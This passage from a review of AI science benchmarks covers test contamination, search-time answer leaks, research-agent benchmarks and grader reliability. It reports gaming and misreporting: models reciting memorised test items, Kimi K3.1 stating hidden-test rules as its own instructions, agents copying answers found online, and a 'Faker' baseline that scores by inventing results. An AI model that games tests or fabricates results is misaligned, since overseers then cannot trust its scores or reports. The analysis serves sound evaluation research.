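When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gains from the leak hardly changed. Changing the layout of the data or the program still left gains of between 2.8 and 5.6 points. A model can therefore still benefit from a leak after the question is reworded, so an unchanged score doesn't show that the model is uncontaminated. A lower score doesn't prove contamination either, because the new wording may be harder.

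### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) provides much more direct evidence. The team studied base models, which have gone through the main stage of training but have not yet learned to behave as assistants, and which continue whatever text they receive. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, as in a normal evaluation, but did not let it stop after its answer. Some models went on to write out the next questions in the test, with their answers, although none of this was in the prompt.

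The rule for counting a question as leaked was strict. The model had to reproduce the whole question, every option and the correct answer, with only capitals and spacing allowed to differ. The team ran four open models on 20 benchmarks. These are the rates for five of them:

| Benchmark | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | MiMo V2.5 | Hy3 preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
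| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *SuperGPQA* | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ERNIE results are hard to explain unless the model had seen the tests in training. In one case it wrote 14 of the next 15 OpenBookQA questions exactly and in the test's order. In another it reproduced a programming problem, including the original's misspelling "examble". The order of the questions suggests that the training data contained copies of the test files rather than just scattered quotations. This would also explain why Xu and colleagues found so little of HumanEval on web pages while two of these models could recite most of it.

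Results on WinoGrande, one benchmark in the study, can falsely suggest contamination. It consists of paired sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models recovered between 12% and 15% of the benchmark, and Qin and colleagues rightly don't count this as evidence of a leak.

When Baidu released its ERNIE model on 5 November, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) that, by Baidu's own results, the model led the other three in several areas. Baidu calls it "a clean research baseline" in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026), but this refers to the lack of any later training, not to leaked tests. Baidu does not seem to have replied publicly to the findings.

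### How much the recited questions were worth

Qin and colleagues recalculated each model's average with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2 to 68.6 and from first place to last, while MiMo lost 5.0 points and the other two lost 1.5 or less. This overcorrects, because a model would have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without help. In the earlier example, it would lower the score from 68% to 48%, when the true score is 60%. Leaving out the leaked questions would give 60%.

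ERNIE's results look quite different on that basis:

| Benchmark | All questions | Leaked questions marked wrong | Leaked questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (six problems) |

Without the leaked questions, ERNIE averages about 84 across all 20 benchmarks, still ahead of the other three. This estimate is probably too generous, because if the training data contained whole test files, the model was also trained on the questions it did not reproduce. The two corrections are best read as a lower and an upper limit.

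The clearest case is GPQA, where ERNIE recited 155 of the 448 questions and answered 118 of those (76%) correctly in the normal test. On the other 293 it scored 50%, about the same as its rivals, which scored between 48% and 51% on the whole set. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, the leak raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points and let it correctly answer roughly half of the recited questions it would otherwise have missed. That recall rate is much higher than in Singh's experiment, though far from 100%. On this evidence, ERNIE is about as good as its rivals at graduate-level science questions.

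### Whether contamination is getting worse

The base-model results do not establish the trend claimed in the paper's title. They cover four models from different companies, with no earlier version of ERNIE, and two of the four show few leaks. The method also needs access to a base model, which the leading American companies rarely release, so nobody outside those companies can run it on Claude or GPT-6.

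The evidence from agents includes a comparison between a model and its predecessor. Schaeffer and Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1, an open Chinese model, sometimes stated rules from the hidden tests of a benchmark called Terminal-Bench as if they were part of its instructions. Qin and colleagues repeated the check on 63 tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one such rule on nine tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When Qin and colleagues asked the models to list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6.

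One of these tasks involved measuring the radioactivity of food. K3.1 considered adding a correction to its calculation for a physical reason, but left it out because of a rule that it attributed to its instructions. The task contained no such rule. The answer without the correction fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

The difference between the two models is too large to dismiss as chance. The individual cases are less certain, because another language model picked them out and some hidden rules are easy to guess. For example, on a task about writing four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but any harmony textbook gives ranges for the four voices. Asking a model to list instructions may also encourage it to make some up.

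Lower scores on altered versions of familiar tasks also suggest contamination. On 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The altered tasks may simply be harder, as with reworded exam questions. Contamination is clearly severe in some recent open models, but it is still uncertain whether it is increasing across the field.

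### Finding the answers during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to describe how an agent can find a benchmark question next to its answer and copy the answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of this problem and detect each with a different method.

At the lowest level, the search results include pages connected with a benchmark. Wang and colleagues detect these by searching the web addresses for patterns such as a benchmark's name or a site that hosts datasets or exam questions. At the next level, the agent opens a page that contains the text of the question or its source but not the answer. To detect this, they measure the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, as a fraction of the question's length. At the highest level,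 the page also gives the answer, and a model judges whether it does. When people checked the model's judgments on one set, it had found 83% of the real cases and flagged no page wrongly.

They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, Alibaba's open research agent, on six sets of medical questions:

| Questions | Number | Agent found the answer online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
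| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| HLE, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The agent did much better on questions whose answers it found, getting about 95% of them right on MedMCQA. Lower levels of leakage had no consistent effect, and the agent did worse on some sets when its search results included benchmark pages. This makes sense, since a link to a dataset site may have nothing to do with the question.

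Wang and colleagues conclude from the HLE questions that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 where no suspicious link appeared (20.8%). But the two sets contain different questions, and the same comparison on MedMCQA would suggest that leaks lower scores. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 HLE questions, so those answers can have added at most 2 points to its score.

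The experiment compares groups of questions and switches search off entirely. It does not block only the pages that leak answers, so the effect of doing that has to be estimated. On MedMCQA, search raised the score by 15 points, of which leaks probably account for 2 to 5. The lower figure comes from leaving out the questions whose answers the agent found, which reduces the score from 87.3% to 84.9%. The higher figure assumes that the agent would have done no better on those questions than it did without search. On HLE and MedXpertQA, search added 9 and 12 points with very few leaked answers. Unless the detection missed many leaks, most of the gain from search apparently did not come from them.

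A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on a score. Gemini Deep Research, Google's research agent, visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. An agent that already gets 97% right can gain only about 2 points from leaks at that rate.

### Why science tests are especially exposed

A tester can run an exam such as GPQA offline, but some science tests need web access because searching the literature is part of the skill being tested. A model searching for relevant papers can also find the answer key.

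In science it is also harder to say what counts as a leak. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as medical journals, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose designers made the questions from the abstracts of published articles. Finding those articles is a success if the aim is to test whether an agent can find and read the right source, but it invalidates a test of whether the agent can reach the conclusion from other evidence.

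SGI-Bench's deep research questions have the same problem, because their answers also come from existing work. The questions are now behind a login, which makes the answer key harder to find, but the source papers are as accessible as before. Leaving the papers accessible is reasonable for a test of literature search, but a benchmark that claims to test discovery would have to hide them too.

### What each protection stops

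No single countermeasure addresses both kinds of contamination, and the more effective ones usually make it harder for outsiders to check a benchmark or repeat a result.

| Protection | What it stops | What still gets through | Cost to openness and reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker strings | copies of the benchmark's files, if developers filter them out | quotations, paraphrases, careless or dishonest developers | almost none |
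| Private questions | web copies and most searches | leaks by people with access | outsiders can't check the questions or rerun the test |
| Fresh or unpublished problems | training before the problems existed | later training, once the problems are public | a constant need for new problems, and scores that don't compare across editions |
| Rewritten questions | reciting an old answer, if the answer has changed | knowledge of a leak that still applies | new errors and a different level of difficulty |
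| Blocked sites | known copies during a search | copies on other sites | some useful sources disappear, and block lists differ |
| Transcript review | nothing in advance, but it finds answers copied from the web | training contamination | full records of each run, which many companies don't release |

A marker string is a long random code that benchmark designers put in their files. Developers can search for it and delete any document that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. GPQA's files carry one, yet ERNIE recited a third of the questions. A quotation in a paper usually leaves the marker out, and developers don't have to run the filter. Every benchmark should still have a marker, because adding one takes little effort.

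Private questions protect much better against copying than public ones, but there is too little data to tell whether they slow saturation. They aren't perfectly secret, since anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. Secrecy can also make mistakes harder to find. FutureHouse could challenge answers in HLE because the questions were public, whereas many of the errors in FrontierMath's private problems went unnoticed for more than a year.

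Problems based on unpublished work, like many of those in TheoPhysEval, avoid past leaks without needing permanent secrecy, but they begin to lose this protection once the designers publish them. To keep a benchmark fresh, designers must repeatedly ask experts for new problems, and scores may rise between editions because the problems are easier rather than because the models are better. Testing some of the same models on both editions helps to separate these causes, but it requires rerunning old models, which is possible only while companies still offer them.

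Rewriting questions works best when it changes the answer. Fang and colleagues change the passage that a question refers to, for example by replacing Dubai with Mars, so that a model that relies on memory gives the wrong answer. Most models scored lower on the altered passages, though some of the drop may reflect confusion over text that contradicts what they learned in training, rather than memorised questions. The method also suits reading tests better than science tests. An examiner can change the numbers in a calculation, but a chemistry question based on a false boiling point would no longer test knowledge of chemistry.

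Blocking websites has a similar drawback for research agents, because two of the sites that Wang and colleagues consider likely sources of leaks, GitHub and Hugging Face, also host code and data that scientists use every day. Wang and colleagues suggest having every agent search the same closed collection of documents, which makes results easier to repeat. But a fixed collection goes out of date, and searching it is more orderly than searching the open web. They also recommend requiring people to register for access to benchmark files and banning them from sharing the questions. Researchers could still inspect the questions, but somebody would have to enforce the ban.

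Transcript review can show exactly where an answer came from and catch other shortcuts in long research tasks, but it requires a complete record of the agent's searches and the pages it opened. Wang and colleagues could inspect every step of the open Tongyi agent, but the commercial agents gave them only final answers, summaries and lists of web addresses.

The most practical compromise is to publish most of a benchmark and hold back a smaller set of the same kind and difficulty, as HLE's organisers did. Outsiders can then check the public questions, and comparing scores on the two sets can reveal contamination. With 2,500 public and 500 private questions, a gap of about 5 points is enough to rule out chance, so a model that scored 68% on the public set and 60% on the private set would stand out. A leak that raised the public score by only 1 point would be too small to detect.

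## Agents given whole research tasks

An agent given a whole research task receives a goal, some data and a computer, works for between a few minutes and two days, and delivers a report or a working result. It makes most of the decisions about what to do next, which the designers of a question set make in advance. An early mistake can spoil all the later work, unlike in SGI-Bench, where the tasks are separate.

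These tests are expensive to run, so each has only 6 to 40 tasks. Their designers also disagree about what counts as success. Some compute it from measurements, some compare the agent's work with a published paper or a required plan, and some judge the evidence for whatever the agent chooses to claim.

### Choosing experiments on a budget

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) turns six published laboratory studies into "campaigns" in which an agent decides what to measure. The agent starts with some measured examples and a list of candidates. It orders measurements in three or four batches, studying the results of each before ordering the next. It then submits a small program that predicts how well any candidate would perform. SDE's projects also let a model learn from results, but there a fixed search program decides which candidates to keep.

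| Campaign | What the agent looks for | Measurements | Candidates | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclease | enzyme variants that break down DNA better than the natural one | 384 | 20,000 | 8 of 30 |
| Biosensor | protein variants that respond to lead but not to zinc | 30 | 677 | 7 of 30 |
| Propylene | copper alloys that help turn carbon dioxide into propylene | 60 | 736 | 6 of 30 |
| Suzuki | the best conditions for a common type of chemical reaction | 192 | 2,764 | 12 of 30 |
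| Oxygen evolution | metal oxides that help to release oxygen from water | 192 | 3,419 | 13 of 30 |
| Coercivity | magnetic alloys that are hard to demagnetise | 64 | 604 | 5 of 30 |

No new experiments take place. In five campaigns a "lab" program looks up the recorded measurements, and in the propylene campaign it uses a statistical model from the original study. The lab program also keeps the official record of what the agent ordered. The agent can't edit that record, so it gains nothing by inventing measurements.

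A trial passes only if the agent clears two thresholds, which Wen and Liu call gates. The discovery gate depends on how many good candidates the agent measured. The learning gate depends on how well its program ranks a separate set of candidates that it had no way to measure. The formula for the ranking, known as normalised discounted cumulative gain, is

(1/Z) × Σ rᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where the sum runs over the top places in the program's ranking. Here rᵢ is the amount by which the candidate in place i really beats a baseline, or zero if it doesn't, and Z is the sum for a perfect ranking, which therefore scores 1.

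Suppose only the top three places count and there are three useful candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1. A perfect ranking totals 3 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 = 4.76, which is Z. A program that puts a useless candidate first, followed by the two best, totals 0 + 3/1.58 + 2/2 = 2.89, or 0.61 after dividing by Z. Putting the three useful candidates in reverse order would score 0.79. A useless candidate in first place therefore lowers the score more than reversing the useful ones, which seems right for a chemist who can test only the top few.

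### Thirty measurements for a lead sensor

The biosensor campaign comes from work on testing drinking water for lead. The sensor is a protein that switches on a fluorescent signal when it detects certain metals. In its natural form it responds strongly to zinc and poorly to lead, and the agent has to find variants that do the opposite.

The agent first receives results for variants with a single change at one of 89 positions in the protein. It then orders from a list of 677 variants with changes at 49 other positions, so the first results help only a little. Of the 677, 58 are good enough to count as hits. The agent orders three batches of ten, and at least 21 of the 30 must be hits.

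Testing in random order would find about three hits. Wen and Liu's reference solution finds 24 by first testing the changes that appear in the most combinations on the list, then building on the ones that work. Because the gate requires a 70% hit rate overall, a slow start is hard to make up. Agents that passed averaged seven hits in the first batch, while those that failed averaged seven only in the last. An agent with four, six and seven hits in its three batches would finish with 17.

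Seven hits out of ten is a surprisingly good first batch when fewer than one variant in ten qualifies. The number of changes in a variant is a strong clue, presumably because the original researchers combined changes they already had reason to like. A strategy that orders the variants with the most changes and ignores every result finds 23 hits, but it fails the learning gate by a wide margin. The successful agents probably used this clue to some extent, which is sensible but isn't learning from experiments.

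Claude Opus 5.5 failed all three attempts, with scores corresponding to 16, 19 and 17 hits, although its rankings were good enough every time. GPT-6 Astra passed twice with exactly 21 hits and failed once with 19. Only a handful of measurements separates the two models, although the results table shows two passes against none.

### What each gate catches

Wen and Liu found simple strategies that pass one gate and fail the other. In the Suzuki campaign, they fitted a standard predictor to the 192 best reaction conditions, which no real agent could have known. The discovery score was more than twice the threshold, but the ranking fell 14% short, plausibly because the predictor had seen almost no failures. In the coercivity campaign, spreading the measurements evenly over the alloys with little iron gave a good ranking but only about half the required discovery score.

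Agents can fail in the same ways. On the nuclease campaign, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced one of the best rankings and found 195 improved enzymes, when it needed 190. It failed because most were near-copies of each other, and the enzymes belonged to 142 families rather than the 175 required to pass. A laboratory that wanted several different starting points would agree with that verdict, but one that needed a single better enzyme might be happy with the result.

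Of the 129 trials that failed, 29 missed only the discovery gate, 34 missed only the learning gate and 66 missed both. The balance varies a lot between campaigns. In the propylene campaign, 19 of the 24 failed trials missed only the learning gate, while in the biosensor campaign, 14 of 23 missed only the discovery gate.

### The results of 180 trials

Ten models attempted each campaign three times, most of them in their developer's own coding agent. In all, 51 of the 180 trials passed.

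| Model | Trials passed | Cost of all 18 trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 of 18 (72%) | $190 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 18 (67%) | $173 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 of 18 (44%) | $52 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 7 of 18 (39%) | $45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5 of 18 (28%) | $7 |

The other five models each passed at most two trials. Astra passed only one more trial than Opus, and with 18 trials the margin of error on Astra's 72% is about 21 points either way. The gap between the top two models and the other five is too large to be due to chance.

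Astra took about half an hour per trial. Wen and Liu estimate that an expert would need 8 to 12 hours, but they give no results for experts, so it is unclear whether a good scientist would score above or below 72%.

The coercivity task had the fewest passes. The good alloys fall into two separate groups, and the agent doesn't know how many groups there are. One group lies among mixtures of cobalt and nickel, which earlier research points to. An agent that finds only that group can score at most 0.25 on discovery, below the threshold of 0.60. In 9 of the 30 trials, the agent never reached the second group. Scientists also make this mistake when they stop looking because they have found the answer they expected.

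Wen and Liu contrast their test with Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows in which the agent works on data it already has. Three of the models they tested also appear on that leaderboard and rank in the same order there, with Opus 5.5 2nd, Terra 11th and Luna 17th. Three models are too few to establish much, but choosing experiments and carrying out a given analysis may well draw on overlapping abilities.

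### Closing off shortcuts

An agent should not be able to pass a campaign without learning from its measurements, so Wen and Liu looked for clues in the original data and removed them. In the nuclease data, one column gave each variant's group. The share of good variants ranged from 0.5% in one group to 76% in another, so the column was close to an answer key. In the coercivity campaign, measuring the 64 alloys nearest to an equal mix of cobalt and nickel would find 39 of the 60 best, so Wen and Liu made half of the discovery score depend on whichever group the agent covered less well.

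They then checked that an agent that does nothing fails, that the reference solution passes, and that simple predictors with no new measurements fail the learning gate. For four campaigns, they repeated these checks on 24 or 30 random splits of the data into candidates and hidden test items. Most benchmarks are not checked this carefully, and the checks exposed some weaknesses. Choosing the biosensor variants with the most changes still passed both gates on 2 of the 30 splits. The reference solution for oxygen evolution passed with only 6 of 12 orderings of the candidate list, because it breaks ties by position.

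The audit can't show whether the models memorized the published results. All six studies are public, the oldest since 2018, so they may have been in the training data. The no-measurement predictors are simple rules and small statistical models that weren't trained on papers, so their scores don't indicate how well an agent could do from memory. Blocking the known sources during a trial doesn't remove what a model already learned in training. A direct check would be to ask each agent to rank the hidden candidates before it orders any measurements.

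### Rediscovering published results

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory released in June, has 40 tasks in ten disciplines. For each task, experts chose a published paper and hid it from the agent. The agent receives the paper's question, its raw data and some related literature, and must analyse the data and write a report. In one astronomy task, the agent uses measurements of two black holes to work out which masses are impossible for a hypothetical type of very light particle.

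The experts also broke each paper's main results into weighted criteria, and GPT-5.1 scores the agent's report against them from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means that the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's, and a higher score means that it is stronger. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 20.7, so if the scale is linear, its evidence was about two fifths as good as that of the published papers.

That was the best result among the 17 models that the laboratory ran in a simple common program. The best of seven specialised research agents, Claude Code with the older Opus 4.6, scored 21.5. Even picking the best model for each task gives an average of only 26.5. Scores also depended on the agent software, with GPT-5.4 averaging 12.8 in one program and 18.8 in another. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would achieve.

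An agent can reach a correct result and still score low. In one physics task, agents had to estimate how faithfully a quantum computer had run a set of random circuits. The agent OpenClaw correctly found that fidelity falls as the circuits get deeper, and earned 47 and 40 out of 50 on two criteria. But it left out most of the checks in the original paper, including a separate model that predicts the fidelity from the errors of the individual operations. Its total was 27.45, the highest of any agent program on that task.

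The laboratory sorted the failures in 280 runs and found that many came from a method, baseline or validation that differed from the target paper's. Some of these were surely mistakes, but a different method is not always worse. Although the designers describe the target paper as a reference study rather than an answer key, agents will tend to lose points for a sound alternative when the criteria come from one paper's figures. A second group of scientists who worked from the same data without seeing the paper might also score below 50. Their score would be a better standard for the agents than the original authors' choices.

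### Completing a required plan

AstaBench's end-to-end tasks specify much more of the work. Each task in the harder set, E2E-Bench-Hard, gives the agent a hypothesis, the methods to compare and the metrics to report. The agent then writes the code, runs the experiments and describes the results. All 40 tasks concern AI and language processing. A model grades each task by answering about 13 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent tested for statistical significance, based on the report, the code and the output files.

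In *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, Li, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) reported a score of 81.6% for their own agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model. The next entry on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Allen Institute's version of ReAct, scored 65.5%. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two systems used different models, tools and computing environments. The Qiushi team also picked a working mode for each task, which is a small amount of human help.

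The score of 82% is the average share of required items that the agent completed. The agent completed every item on four of the 40 tasks (10%), roughly as expected from that average. An agent with an independent 82% chance of completing each of 13 items would complete them all about 8% of the time.

An agent can also earn marks by writing plausible results without doing any of the work. AstaBench includes a baseline called Faker, a language model instructed to make up its results, and it scored 25.4%. Other agents' scores are therefore better compared with that figure than with zero.

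The rubric does not reward a result for being positive or new. Penalizing honest negative results would encourage agents to hide them. In one task, Qiushi found that a method of planting hidden triggers in a classifier was too weak to have the predicted effect. It reported this plainly and scored 94%, losing a mark only for not varying the amount of tampered training data.

### Judging claims without an answer key

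In Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *TruthInsightBench*, the agent decides for itself what to claim. It receives a neutral goal and the data from one of 40 published studies, and a model judge marks each of its claims on 29 items. The items cover six properties:

| Property of a claim | Points | Share that four agents earned |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that others can trace and check | 45 | 78–81% |
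| Robustness to changes in method or sample | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls and rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Support from other data | 10 | below 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A clear way to prove it wrong | 5 | 29–33% |

In one chemistry task, the data contain sharp spikes that look like a new physical effect but may come from the method used to fill in values between measurements. Repeating the analysis with a different method would show which, but agents seldom ran controls of this kind.

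The four agent programs averaged between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, which makes them look better than the results in the table do. An agent's two best claims can earn up to 80 points, and they earned about 44. Most of the remaining points came from bonuses for making several decent claims and for matching the original study's findings. An agent can get close to 60 with hardly any controls, so the six separate rates are more useful than the total.

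All four programs ran on the same mid-range model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off. This setup works well for showing that the programs themselves made little difference. It can't support Yang and colleagues' broader conclusion that genuine scientific discovery is out of reach for current agents, especially now that AI systems have produced accepted results outside such tests. Some tasks also supply only one block of data, so an agent has little chance of earning the points for support from other data.

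*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for understanding more directly, with newer models. Each of its 26 problems starts from something that puzzled specialists, such as two turbulence models whose predictions of the same fusion reactor's power differ by a factor of two. The agent has four hours to run up to 1,000 rounds of experiments on a simulator or similar system. It submits an explanation, a program that uses the explanation to make predictions, and a laboratory notebook.

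Part of the score comes from the accuracy of the predictions, and the rest comes from 306 yes-or-no questions about scientific insights that a good explanation should support. If the explanation contradicts a basic assumption of the field, the agent scores zero for that problem.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | 47.4% | 47.4% | 48.8% |
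| Insight questions | 42.4% | 29.4% | 69.7% |
| Problems with a violated assumption | 15 of 26 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Combined score | 29.8% | 28.7% | 63.7% |

The agents predict about as well as the human solutions but explain much less. A good part of the gap in the combined score comes from the zero given for violating an assumption. Without that penalty, Fable would have scored roughly 44%. The comparison also favours the humans, because their solutions represent the current state of research on each problem and took far more than four hours' work, and many of the insight questions come from that same research.

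Geng and colleagues also showed Fable the insight questions in advance on two problems. Insight's contribution to its score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. Fable could evidently do more of the necessary analysis once it knew what to look for. LabBench's finding that a one-sentence hint was often enough supports this, but nobody supplies such hints in real research.

### How well the graders agree with experts

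Wen and Liu avoid unreliable judges because a program can calculate both of their gates. The other tests all depend on language models to judge long reports, and there is little evidence that these judges agree with experts.

On EurekaBench, the judges may run their own simulations to decide whether an explanation supports an insight. When Geng and colleagues took the simulator away from the judges, Fable's score on the insight questions fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so nearly half of the credit had depended on work the judges did after the agent had finished. Experts who reviewed a selection of the submissions thought some of the automated verdicts were too generous. A fusion scientist rated Fable's work above the other submissions they had read, but closer to a master's student's than a researcher's. The experts gave overall opinions instead of marking each question, so their rate of agreement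 with the judges can't be calculated. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also among the models tested.

A judge can also be too strict. One AstaBench task loosely described an existing tool, FactCC, as extracting facts from text, when it checks whether a sentence is consistent with a document. Qiushi detected the discrepancy and built a consistency checker. The judge marked the item as missing, probably because it followed the task's wording.

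Changing the judge may also change scores substantially. Li and colleagues reported that AstaBench's own agents completed up to about 70% of the steps in these tasks, but the best of them now scores 56.8% on the leaderboard. The most likely explanation is a new judge, because the current one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is newer than the original results. If Faker's 25.4% came from the old judge, the floor could be lower under the current one.

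Yang and colleagues have not yet compared their judge with experts, though they plan to. A large gap between two agents' scores probably reflects a real difference, but the absolute level of a score means little until someone has compared each test's judge with experts.

### How research agents fail

The failures fall into four broad kinds, and a single score often makes them look alike.

| Kind of failure | Example | Effect on the score |
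|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | Fable suspected that a result in its fusion study came from a numerical setting, but never changed the setting to find out | lost marks, if the rubric covers the missing test |
| Software setup | Qiushi could not use two older language models that a task required | lost 6 of 13 items |
| Giving up early | Qiushi ended a task after 13 steps with half of the required items missing | lost 6 of 12 items |
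| Fabricated results | Faker invented a report without running anything | gained about 25% |

Qiushi scored 54% on the task with the missing models and 50% on the one it ended early. The first score reflects the computer it ran on more than its ability, since most of the missing items depended on those two models. The second might have improved if the agent had continued. Across the 40 tasks, though, Qiushi's score did not correlate with the amount of text it processed, and one of its four perfect scores came from a run of only 20 steps.

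Scientific weaknesses were more common than failures to complete the task. All 180 trials of Autonomous Science Bench ended with a complete set of measurements and a valid program. In the *ResearchClawBench* runs, missing or mismatched science also outnumbered cases where the agent produced nothing usable. Qiushi most often lost marks for not repeating an experiment or not testing whether a difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues found the same gap in robustness with a much weaker set-up.

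A valid program can still contain a mistake that looks like poor science. In one oxygen-evolution trial, MiniMax M3 found many good oxides, but its ranking scored only 1% of the threshold, compared with about 80% in its other two attempts. A coding mistake, such as ranking the candidates from worst to best, seems more likely than a complete failure to learn. The published results record all three attempts the same way, as not passing.

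Fabrication is the most serious of the four for anyone who relies on the score, because it raises the score instead of lowering it. Each test guards against it differently. Wen and Liu's lab program keeps its own record of the measurements, the AstaBench judge checks for matching code and output files, and Yang and colleagues deduct points when an agent's own results contradict its claim. *ResearchClawBench* mainly grades the final report, so an invented number is more likely to go undetected. All seven research agents scored above 70 out of 100 for the professionalism of their reports, but averaged about 16 against the papers' criteria.

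## Comparing scores with research that AI has carried out

By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that specialists had pursued for decades, so benchmark scores can now be set against real research. Readers of a leaderboard can easily move from "this model scores high on science tasks" to "this model can do science on its own". That inference takes four steps:

1. The tasks represent the ability to do science.
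2. Leaks, tuning and generous marking have not inflated the score.
3. The ability carries over to problems that nobody has solved.
4. No person supplies the parts of research that the test leaves out.

Score inflation is probably a small problem for a strong model with a high exam score, since most of the leaks that researchers have measured raised scores by a few points. It is a bigger problem for long reports. On EurekaBench, nearly half of Claude Fable 5.1's credit on the insight questions depended on simulations that the judges ran. Results on TheoPhysEval's unpublished problems show that skill carries over to new calculations that take about a day, although someone already knew how to do each one. LabBench is a reason for caution about human help, because a one-sentence hint often showed that agents had knowledge they had failed to use. Few benchmark designers have tested whether their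 tasks represent scientific ability, which careful question selection alone cannot establish.

### Separating ability from model size

Psychologists infer an ability from the pattern of scores across many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, does the same for language models. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. The tasks include working out who ends up with which object after a series of swaps, and detecting sarcasm.

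The standard method, factor analysis, treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden abilities plus an error:

sᵢ = wᵢ₁f₁ + wᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ.

Here sᵢ is a model's score on test i, the f's are its abilities, and the weights show how much the test depends on each ability. The error eᵢ covers anything specific to that test, such as an awkward answer format. A computer finds the weights that best reproduce the correlations between tests. If two mathematics tests depend heavily on one ability and a history test does not, that is evidence that the mathematics tests measure something the history test doesn't.

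Kearns argues that this method can mislead with language models because larger models do better at almost everything. The analysis may therefore pick up a model's size and present it as an ability. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", which makes each ability depend on size:

fₖ = cₖ log n + rₖ,

where n is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cₖ is how fast ability k grows with size, and rₖ is the part that size does not explain.

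Kearns also converts the scores, because they usually rise with ability along an S-shaped curve and factor analysis assumes a straight line. Apart from a shift and a change of scale, a score s becomes log[(s − g)/(1 − s)], where g is the score for blind guessing. On a test with two options, scores of 60%, 75% and 90% become −1.4, 0 and 1.4, and 98% becomes 3.2, so the last few points before the ceiling count for more.

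Without either change, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. With both changes, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning mixed with intuition about language, and the third as keeping track of many steps, which appears mainly in the largest models. The thesis concludes that the single dominant factor was a proxy for model size.

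The results don't quite support that conclusion. Kearns also ran a version that converts the scores but ignores size, and its three main factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The conversion therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, while the term for size changed little.

Kearns also tested the method on scores that were not used to fit it, leaving out each set of puzzles in turn. The models with the lowest 80% of scores were used to estimate how that set depends on the abilities, and the estimate was used to predict the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone, and the abilities gave better predictions than size on all 19 sets. A rival method without an error term averaged 1.47, but its difference from 1.16 is not statistically significant, and about 70% of that difference comes from one set of puzzles.

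So a model's estimated abilities are more informative than its size, at least for puzzles of this kind. The thesis does not test whether any science score is valid. None of the 19 sets resembles research, and Kearns did not use the GPQA results available on the leaderboard that supplied the data. A similar study of scientific ability would need hundreds of models with scores on many tests, some scientific and some not, whereas SGI-Bench has published idea scores for 24 models.

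### One general factor or a scientific one

Kearns summarises three similar earlier studies, by Burnell and colleagues (2023), Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ruan and colleagues (2024). They used different tests and methods, so the entries in the last column of this table are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models | Average correlation between tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
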